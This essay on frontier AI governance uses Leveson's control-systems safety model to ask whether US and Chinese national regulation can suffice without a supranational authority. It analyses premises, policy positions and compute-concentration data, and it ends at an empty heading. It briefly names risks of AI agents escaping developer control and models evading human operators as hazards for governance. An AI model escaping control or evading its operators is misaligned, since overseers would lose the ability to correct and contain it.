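# Whether national control in the United States and China is enough to govern frontier AI

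## Controllers, levels and what "supranational" means

Frontier AI means AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. They are mostly large general-purpose models and the agents that developers build on them, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Few companies and institutes can train such systems, and most of those that do are based in the United States or China. These two states are therefore the main host jurisdictions, meaning states whose law applies directly to a frontier developer because the developer is there. Most third states (states other than these two) are affected by these systems but have no direct control over their developers.

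The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, lists five groups of danger, from criminal misuse and false information to catastrophic loss of human control. Governments try to limit such dangers chiefly through national law. Some people conclude that if Washington and Beijing each controlled their own developers well, the world would need no authority above states. Whether they are right depends on what control requires and what exactly their conclusion rules out. Safety engineers have a vocabulary for describing what control requires, since they have long had to decide how many controllers a dangerous process needs and what should oversee them.

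### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduces STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Under STAMP, a system is safe as long as something enforces its constraints, the limits on its behaviour that keep it out of dangerous states. An accident means that this enforcement was inadequate, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Older methods of accident analysis look instead for a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break.

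*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, as an example. During a restart, an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this also trapped gas. The operators kept heating the reactor because everyone at the plant believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid around it. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor burst even though no safety device had failed.

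The basic unit in STAMP is a loop in which a controller issues control actions to a process and receives feedback on what the process is doing. The controller may be a person, a program, a board of managers or a government agency. It also needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how it will respond. At Moerdijk the operators' process model was wrong, and their actions made sense given that model. When the controller is a government, its control actions are licences, orders and fines, and its feedback comes from reports, inspections and, at worst, accidents.

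These loops stack into levels. Congress and the state legislatures are at the top of Leveson's general diagram, where they pass laws and set up and fund agencies. Regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations are on the next level, followed by company management, then the managers of a project or plant, and finally the operator and the machine. Each level places constraints on the one below and receives information back from it. Leveson adds a principle from systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

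Leveson's diagram ends at the national legislature, but this does not support national control. A footnote explains that she used the United States because she knows it, and that the model would need changes for other countries. Her own analysis goes above the national level when the facts warrant it. In 1995 an American Airlines crew flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer and selected the wrong radio beacon. Leveson's explanations include the lack of a single worldwide standard for suppliers of electronic navigation databases.

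System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the model into a procedure, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides into four steps. First, analysts identify the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then invert each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must stay at least that far apart. Second, the analysts draw the control structure. Third, they search it for control actions that could cause a hazard. Fourth, they work out why a controller might take such an action, or why a correct command might not be carried out.

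Whether an analysis finds a missing level of control can depend on where the analyst sets the system's boundary. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer and set the boundary at the company. They note that when a company loses secrets to theft, the result for society may be the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous capability, and they treat society as a stakeholder one level above the company. The same choice arises with states. An analyst who models the United States and China as two separate systems will not find a missing level between them, because neither system extends beyond one country.

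Researchers have only recently begun applying STAMP to AI. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used STPA to map how a Dutch municipality governs a tool for deciding on welfare benefits, which is very different from a frontier model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), is closer to the subject, but it leaves systems with no single controller, such as two sovereign states, to later work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI at all. STAMP is therefore best used as a source of good questions about governance, and it cannot prove that a given arrangement is safe.

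### What a controller needs

Leveson, drawing on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives four conditions that anyone must meet to control anything. For example, a national regulator that licenses the training of frontier models would have to meet them to control a developer in its territory.

1. The controller must have a goal. The regulator's might be that the developer releases no model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the statute also tells the regulator to keep the developer ahead of foreign rivals, it has two goals, and some day it will have to choose.
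2. The controller must be able to affect the process. The regulator can refuse a licence, stop a training run or fine the company. It loses much of this power if the developer moves the run abroad, or publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download.
3. The controller must have an adequate model of the process. Suppose the regulator assumes that dangerous capabilities appear only above a certain amount of computing power, and the developer reaches them with less. The regulator will then leave the run alone, and will have applied its own rule correctly.
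4. The controller must be able to observe the process. The regulator needs test results, incident reports and probably inspectors on the premises, since a developer's own documents show mainly what the developer intends.

The Dutch regulators at Moerdijk had a goal and legal powers but were weak on the fourth condition. Leveson recounts that they checked at annual inspections that companies had the right procedures on paper, but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them, partly because they lacked resources. They did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

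AI shows signs of the same weakness. In the published safety frameworks of frontier developers and the laws that apply to them, Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no responsible person or body assigned. These included the authority to pause or restrict a system, incident reporting, and the assessment of catastrophic risk with its quarterly summaries. The last corresponds to duties under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Owners may well exist inside the companies, as the researchers say, but an outsider cannot tell. Governments have gaps too. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That figure covers all 24 countries together, so it doesn't show how either host state performed.

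### Two sound controllers and an unsafe result

Even if both states met all four conditions at home, one kind of hazard would remain. Leveson and Thomas describe a small example from the coast of Washington State, where car ferries connect the islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car does on a ferry. When the ferries docked, the rental cars would not start, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked, but nobody was responsible for considering them together.

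Leveson separates two forms of the problem, drawing on Jacques Leplat's studies of industrial accidents. In a boundary area, where two processes meet, each controller may assume that the other is in charge. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because two departments each waited for the other to repair it. In an overlap area, both controllers act on the same thing and their actions may conflict. Leplat found that 67 percent of the technical incidents with material damage in his steel industry study occurred where activities overlapped, though such areas made up only a small part of the total. Leveson also cites Faverge, who linked the risk to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The US and Chinese governments have no common manager. The 67 percent figure cannot be applied to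 governments, but the mechanism is not specific to the steel industry.

Suppose an American regulator discovers a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, orders the developer to fix the model, and keeps the trick secret so that criminals don't learn it. A Chinese model has the same weakness, but the Chinese regulator has approved it because its tests don't include the trick. Neither regulator has broken its own rules, yet the Chinese model remains vulnerable to anyone who finds the trick.

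A much larger accident can be read in different ways. On 4 November 2006 the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line so that a ship could pass. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, E.ON Netz had told neighbouring operators very late that it was changing the time. It had also paid no specific attention to the different settings of the protection devices at the two ends of another, heavily loaded line. Lines tripped one after another. The grid broke into three areas, according to the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, and more than 15 million households lost supply, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The accident was partly E.ON Netz's own failure, because it had not prepared and checked the new timing. The mismatch in settings is closer to a case of sound controllers, because two settings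 can be dangerous together even if neither is wrong by itself.

In a statement on its *Final Report on the disturbances of 4 November 2006* (2007), UCTE, the grid operators' association, said that the decentralised responsibilities of its members had "demonstrated their efficiency". In the areas short of power, the frequency was back to normal within about 20 minutes. John Mogg, a British regulator who presided over the council of European energy regulators, disagreed, saying in Agence Europe's *Mobilisation of actors to investigate blackout of 4 November* that the blackout proved the need for an integrated grid "subject to proper regulatory oversight". Each side had an interest in its answer, and the operators were talking about recovery while the regulators were talking about prevention. For AI, the strength of the operators' argument depends on how likely recovery is from the accident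 in question, and nobody can count on recovering from the gravest losses.

One remedy for this hazard is to add a level above the two controllers. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft would try to land in Chicago or at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so a controller above the airlines keeps them apart, though this can leave individual flights worse off. But the rental company and the ferry operator did not need a controller above them, because talking to each other would have been enough. Higher levels also react slowly. Leveson observes that standards can take years to change, and that a common response to such delays is to leave decisions to lower levels, which get information sooner. This is a real argument for national control of AI, because the technology changes so quickly.

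### The ladder of arrangements

Several arrangements lie between a world authority and two governments that ignore each other. They differ in which of the four conditions they improve.

| Arrangement | What it consists of | What it adds to control |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel national control | Each host state regulates its own developers, with no binding agreement between them | Nothing beyond what each state manages at home |
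| Dialogue and incident channel | The two states exchange warnings and findings, and promise no particular conduct | Some observation across the border |
| Bilateral agreement | The United States and China make commitments to each other, with or without verification | A shared goal; with verification, reliable observation |
| Club of states | A group of states adopts common rules and may set terms for outsiders | Shared goals among members, and leverage over others |
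| International body | A standing organisation of many states sets standards or inspects | A common model of the risk, and observation by a third party |
| Supranational authority | A body takes decisions that bind states even when they disagree | Power to act on the states themselves |

Verification here means that someone other than the state itself checks whether the state keeps a commitment. The present US-China dialogue belongs on the second rung. The rungs are ordered only roughly by strength, since a close group of American allies could bind its members tightly and still do less about the link between Washington and Beijing than a limited bilateral agreement would.

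Loose use of "supranational" hides how few institutions can bind a state against its will. The European Union can do so in some fields, where a law that most members adopt also binds a member that voted against it. The United Nations Security Council can too, but not when the state is the United States or China, because each holds a veto. Proposals for AI often don't include this power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names four institutions in its full title, the fourth being a US-led partnership of allies. If the two nuclear names are a guide, none of the four is supranational in the strict sense. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports but cannot overrule a government, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds only the states that join it and lets them withdraw. The World Internet Conference uses "coordinated governance"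 to mean cooperation among countries on evaluation, verification, incident response and capacity building, which also doesn't require anyone to overrule a state.

"A supranational level is unnecessary" can therefore be a modest claim or a very bold one. Someone who rejects only the highest level can still want inspectors, treaties and a permanent secretariat. Someone who rejects everything above the bilateral agreement believes that Washington and Beijing can settle the matter between them, with no formal part for third states. The boldest version rejects even the incident channel and relies on each government to look after its own developers. The ferry accident is evidence against this last version, because two sound controllers who never spoke caused it. An exchange of information would have prevented the accident, and the modest version allows for that. To refute the modest version, one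 would have to find a task at which every arrangement by consent fails, such as stopping a host state that has broken its agreement, and show that a binding decision would succeed.

### Unnecessary, infeasible and undesirable

People reject a supranational authority as unnecessary, infeasible or undesirable, and each objection needs different evidence. The authority is unnecessary if other arrangements would prevent the losses in question, infeasible if states would never set it up or would not obey it, and undesirable if it would do more harm than good, for example because a body strong enough to overrule the United States and China could abuse its strength. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates desirability from feasibility when it discusses total control of AI. It accepts that one may ask whether such control would be wise, but says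 it "is not an option on the table". Part of the reason given is that AI capabilities spread quickly to small actors whose practices a state can hardly see. Someone could accept this claim about feasibility and still think that weaker control leaves a serious danger in place.

Even if the US and Chinese governments will never accept an authority above them, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that national control is enough. There may be a danger that no available arrangement can address. Advocates of a world authority can make the opposite mistake when they show that national control has gaps and assume that their institution could exist and would fill them.

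The claim that supranational control is "unnecessary" is also incomplete until someone specifies which losses must be prevented. In STPA, the stakeholders identify the losses, so the list depends on who the stakeholders are. Two governments writing the list alone might include an attack on their own power grids but omit the same attack on a third state's grid. An arrangement can be sufficient to prevent the losses they listed without being sufficient to prevent the one they omitted.

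## The argument that two national controllers suffice

Defenders of national control can argue that every danger that crosses a border starts in some country, and that a government that stops it there protects people abroad as well as its own. Two governments are therefore enough if all the sources are in their countries. This is a good reply to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has argued that national measures alone are insufficient because AI systems and their risks cross borders, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*.

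Few people defend this reply in full, so one has to reconstruct it. Take the losses to be grave ones anywhere in the world, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and does serious damage. The argument then has six premises:

1. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and will stay so.
2. The two states can keep finished systems under their control.
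3. Developers cannot escape control by moving to another country.
4. Both states have the means and the will to control their developers.
5. Rivalry does not push either state to relax its controls.
6. Controls that serve the two states also protect everyone else.

It follows that the world needs no authority above states to prevent these losses.

### Why the conclusion needs all six

One can test a premise by supposing that it is false and the other five are true. If premise 1 were false, a company in a third state might train a model as capable as the American and Chinese ones. The United States and China would have no authority over that company, even if they regulated their own developers perfectly. Three national controllers might work as well as two, but with twenty host states, safety would depend on the most careless of them.

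If premise 2 fails, someone could steal a model and pass it on even if developers stay at home and obey every order. The regulator can punish the developer for poor security, but it cannot recall the copies. Premise 3 overlaps with premise 1, since a developer that leaves also makes development less concentrated. But even if all its rivals stayed, a single company that left would train its models out of reach of both governments. Even a threat to leave may weaken national control if it persuades a government to relax its rules.

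Premise 4 means that both governments meet Leveson's four conditions for control. The argument has to mention will separately because a government that can stop a training run may prefer not to. Premise 5 concerns how pressure affects that will. Suppose both governments require six months of testing before a release, and each then hears that the other country's developers are close to a breakthrough. Each may cut the testing to six weeks, although both would have preferred that both keep to six months.

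Premise 6 can fail even when both regulators do excellent work, if the losses they aim to prevent do not include an attack on a third state's power grid.

If all six premises are true, no dangerous system is outside the reach of an able and willing government. But a willing regulator may not know of a weakness that its foreign counterpart has found and kept secret. The "means" in premise 4 must therefore include warnings from abroad. National control may then work without an authority above states, and perhaps without international inspectors, but it still requires a channel for warnings.

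The conclusion depends on all six premises, so a person can find each one plausible and still reasonably reject the conclusion. As an illustration, someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent sure that all six are true, depending on how far the doubts overlap. If the premises were independent, the figure would be 53 percent. They are probably not independent, since a stolen or published model (premise 2), for example, gives developers in other countries a head start (premise 1).

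But if the premise is false, it would not follow that a higher authority is needed, because no institution at any level can recall a model that strangers have already copied.

### "Enough for now"

Someone who doubts the long-run premises can still argue that two national controllers are enough for a shorter period, such as the next two years. This weaker claim depends less on some premises than on others.

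| Premise | What "enough for now" still needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Concentration | Only that development is concentrated today and for the next two years |
| 2. Control of finished systems | The whole premise, for any model dangerous enough to matter, because copies outlast the two years |
| 3. No escape by moving | Little or nothing, if a move takes longer than two years and threats to move have no effect |
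| 4. Means and will | The whole premise, starting today |
| 5. Rivalry | Only that neither state relaxes its controls during the two years |
| 6. Protection of everyone else | The whole premise, unless the claim shrinks to "enough for the two states" |

The weaker version can therefore drop premise 3 and the long-run parts of premises 1 and 5. But it also requires somebody to notice when the two years, or however long the period lasts, are about to end, and to have time to build something better. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, suggests that a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. If so, "enough for now" is acceptable only if the world can recover from the first crisis.

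"The best that anyone can get now" is a different claim, which needs none of the six premises, only evidence that no higher rung of the ladder can be reached now. Most published positions that look like the strong argument are closer to this claim.

### Parallel safety and domestic governance

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government should reduce the risks because its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the paper after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. He thinks the decisions with the most effect will be made inside the two countries.

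Sheehan nevertheless wants the two sides to talk. They could warn each other of emerging threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can, for instance, discover new pathogens or evade a human operator. Official talks would cover some of this, and experts who do not represent their governments could discuss the less sensitive parts. Knowing how to test for a capability can help a developer build it, so Sheehan would share only what adds much more to safety than to capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, for example, he thinks Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

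Sheehan also wants the talks to reduce the pressure of rivalry. This bears on premise 5, because the strong argument assumes that pressure is harmless. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. Sheehan doesn't expect them to trust each other. He thinks officials can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and can combine that impression with an analysis of the other state's interests to predict what it will do. But this feedback is weak by Leveson's standard, because an American official may learn that a Chinese regulator understands a danger and still not know whether the regulator tested last month's model for it.

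On the ladder, Sheehan accepts the dialogue but sets aside the binding bilateral agreement and the more ambitious international proposals. He thinks binding, enforceable deals are "probably not possible right now" and would treat one as a bonus. Part of his case is closer to an argument about whether an agreement is needed. Even the leading scientists do not know how to keep more powerful systems safe, so he considers it far more important now that both countries get better at building safe AI than that they agree to take the same steps. He also warns against treating safety as a concession that China could trade for looser American controls on chip exports, because a half-hearted effort would not solve the technical problem.

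He concedes that the approach may well be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He therefore does not defend the strong argument. His reliance on self-interest also does not establish premise 6, because a state has good reason to prevent an epidemic that would reach its own cities but much less reason to prevent a fraud that harms only people in a third state.

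Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, puts domestic governance first for partly similar reasons. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* he proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers that chose to join would undergo yearly audits by these bodies and in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do with their models. The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

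Ball accepts that AI may one day become so capable that the world needs a global system to oversee it, but he sees no path to one at present. He cites the decay of international institutions and the broad struggle between the United States and China, which extends to technical standards. He also doubts that a global regime could work even if states wanted it. He argues that each country has a right to decide how to use AI within very wide limits, and he cannot see how anyone would police even those limits without watching every use of AI in the world. The first objection concerns political feasibility. The second concerns both feasibility and desirability, since many people who would like the limits enforced would not accept the surveillance.

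Ball sets aside the global rungs at the top of the ladder. He does not object to diplomacy, and he wants domestic rules that other countries could adopt. He expects the United States to be most likely to seize a brief opportunity for international cooperation if it already has working practices at home. That order is reasonable, because negotiators can more easily agree on a test that somebody has already run. But another government would get only limited assurance from a scheme that an American developer may decline to join.

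Ball could not accept the six premises as they stand either. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, and so to reach many more actors. He notes that people who have a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, often cheaply, and says it is unclear how to solve this problem. He therefore rejects the forward-looking half of premise 1 and seriously doubts premise 2. His case for domestic governance does not depend on either, because he claims only that effort will do the most good there during the transition to advanced AI.

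Chatham House researchers also consider binding international coordination difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions, but they do not put their hopes in domestic control. They believe that most governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to check developers' models independently. If they are right on both points, the obstacles to international coordination do not make premise 4 true.

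### Two superpowers, then an agency

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison came close to stating the first half of premise 1. They wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They did not say this would last. They described a "narrow window" in which the two countries could agree on guidelines, and urged their presidents to use it.

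They also firmly rejected the highest rung. They argued that Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's demand for control by a global governmental body all repeat ideas that failed in the nuclear era. Each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and no great power, they said, has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Their objection is about feasibility, not about whether the world would be safer if states did submit to such a body.

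Kissinger and Allison then described a sequence of steps. A US national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before companies release new models. The two presidents would privately discuss how each saw the dangers and what each was doing about them, and would set up an advisory group of scientists from both countries. However, they wrote that in the longer run "a global AI order will be required". They said formal negotiations, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, should aim to create an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

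The ending is consistent with rejecting world authority, because the IAEA is not supranational. But it differs greatly from the claim that two national controllers suffice. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China had to begin because AI development was concentrated there. They still wanted an institution with many members afterwards, partly because every country would use AI and have its own society to protect.

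Their comparison with nuclear weapons also raises a problem for the agency they wanted. They observed that limits on nuclear arms emerged where each side could check what the other was doing, and that inspectors can count warheads and missiles because these are physical objects. AI is digital, and outsiders have trouble observing its deployment. They did not explain how an agency would overcome this problem. It would also weaken a bilateral agreement with verification, so it is not a reason to prefer either arrangement.

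### The US government's rejection of global rules

The Trump administration has come closer to the strong argument than any of these authors. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, as Axios (2025) reported. Kratsios (2026) went further in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it must serve particular people's needs, and that centralisation in the name of safety increases the danger of tyrannical control.

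These are mainly objections from desirability, but there is also an objection from necessity. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration is sceptical that AI poses risks large enough to merit global rules. Someone who holds this view does not need the six premises, because on this view there is no grave loss for a higher authority to prevent. But anyone who accepts that the risks are grave needs other reasons to reach the administration's conclusion.

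President Trump came closer to claiming that national control is enough at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that the United States would watch the technology closely through its Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). RedState, a conservative opinion site, quotes him at length in *Trump* (2026), including his statement that the department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". Earlier that month, he had claimed that his administration already held tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

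Those statements assert that the means in premise 4 exist. Trump was much less reassuring about the will. He told the same assembly that his government would encourage AI and not rein it in, that whoever wins in AI wins, and that the United States would keep its lead over China. Chatham House says that a state hosting many of the largest AI companies has no reason to accept international limits on them when it can regulate at home "if it so chooses", which leaves open whether it will.

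Trump repeated his position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. He has therefore admitted that rivalry affects how much control he will accept. This counts against premise 5, since domestic rules can slow a developer down just as international ones can.

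In practice, the administration rejects less than "any form" suggests. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments were discussing a channel for AI concerns, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. Four days before the APEC speech, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Washington is thus willing to use a bilateral channel and a group of states, though for purposes much narrower than common safety rules. It still rejects an international body and a supranational authority.

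China's government does not argue that national control by the two countries is enough. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, and in Shenzhen he asked the United States to coordinate with China to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting recorded that Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. In September, China, like the United States, did not join more than 20 countries in calling for binding safety measures. Although Xi has spoken in favour of common rules, Chatham House believes that China cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential model parameters and training processes.

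## How concentrated frontier development is, and how fast it spreads

Premise 1 is that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China and will remain so. Whether it is concentrated there today depends on what one counts. A developer can be legally based in one country and train its models in another, on chips made in a third. Some researchers measure computing power by owner, others measure it by location, and others count leading models or chip factories. Their results differ a good deal.

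### Who owns the computing power, and where it is

Computing power is relatively easy to count because companies buy it as hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

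The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the computing power in China. If the median is right, the Chinese share is closer to 7 or 8 percent.

The 71 percent measures how much capacity American law can reach through its owners, but it is a poor measure of frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta also use many chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. In May 2026 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. Frontier developers used less than half of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

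In *MAD problem* (May 2026), The Economist wrote that America and China "house 90% of the world's frontier computing power", and concluded that only these two have real regulatory clout. The sentence gives no source for this widely repeated figure, which probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). That paper located 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China.

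Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built their dataset from company announcements, existing lists and manual searches. They included computing systems with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The dataset ends in early 2025 and covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. They think the distribution is broadly representative, but warn that country shares may change dramatically. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese data as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure.

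A newer estimate puts the two countries' combined share lower, at 82 percent. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022, and it put 72 percent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The earlier figure of 90 percent came from adding up known large systems, while Epoch AI tracked chips across borders, so the difference does not mean that concentration fell. The American share is similar in both estimates, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also puts it at almost three-quarters for May 2025. Carnegie calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

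The rest of the world's 18 percent share, applied to a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, comes to 3.6 million. That is enough for about 18 machines the size of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, which had 200,000 chips. American companies own some of this capacity, and the rest is spread over many countries and owners, none of whom could easily gather it for a single training run. But a shortage of chips alone would not prevent a determined third state from training a model at the level of early 2025.

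### Where the leading models come from

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and the economy, adds up Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total, in data up to August 2026. Their share is a little smaller when models are simply counted. The chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that also uses Epoch AI's data, appears to list 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom, which gives the two leading countries about 91 percent. Developers elsewhere released the rest but used very little of the training computing power, which suggests that most of their models are far from the frontier.

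Private investment in AI is far larger in the United States than in China, but the performance gap between their best models appears small. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports private investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out public money, so they probably exaggerate the difference in spending. The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing the same index, reports a performance gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and the best Chinese model, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

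RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the same pattern and identifies the American advantage as total computing capacity, which helps a country use AI throughout its economy. The pattern is a reason for caution about premise 1. China comes close to American performance with perhaps a seventh of the computing power, so concentrated hardware does not guarantee that capability stays concentrated.

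### Chips from third states

Advanced chip manufacturing is also highly concentrated, but mostly outside the United States and China. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and the Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Nvidia is one of its customers. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need fast memory, much of which comes from South Korea.

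Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide. He compares this with the supply chain for nuclear material, where each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, has between six and 59.

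China is trying to replace foreign chips, so far with modest results. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a data vendor, reports that of 22 notable models Chinese developers built without foreign partners, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

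This dependence supports the forecast in premise 1, because a third state that wants its own frontier developer must buy from the same few companies, in competition with American firms that can pay more. It also shows that The Economist's conclusion about regulatory clout was too narrow. Taiwan and the Netherlands train few leading models, yet either could slow almost everyone's progress by withholding its products. The United States uses this power by persuading or pressing other governments. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how it restricted chip exports to China from 2022 and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. American control through chips therefore already relies on a group of states.

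### Google DeepMind, Mistral and other awkward cases

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Epoch AI presumes that DeepMind mostly uses Alphabet's chips, and these may be in any country where Google has a data centre. The US government can order Alphabet to stop a training run, and the British government can regulate the London office and its staff, so the developer may receive conflicting orders, as in Leplat's overlap areas.

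Strictly, the United Kingdom is also a host jurisdiction, so premise 1 needs an exception for it. This exception weakens the argument only a little, as long as American law can reach the parent company. Poleg accounts for such cases by dividing each model equally among the countries the database lists for it.

Mistral AI in Paris has no American or Chinese parent. Whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on how close to the highest capability a company has to be. The small share of training computing power outside the United States and China suggests that Mistral is some way behind. But it is also subject to EU regulation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of calculation). The model's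 developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The most prominent developer outside the United States, China and their companies is thus already partly under a supranational authority, the EU, though only a regional one. South Korea's developers answer first to their own government, which brings the number of authorities to at least four, counting the EU as one.

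### How capability spreads

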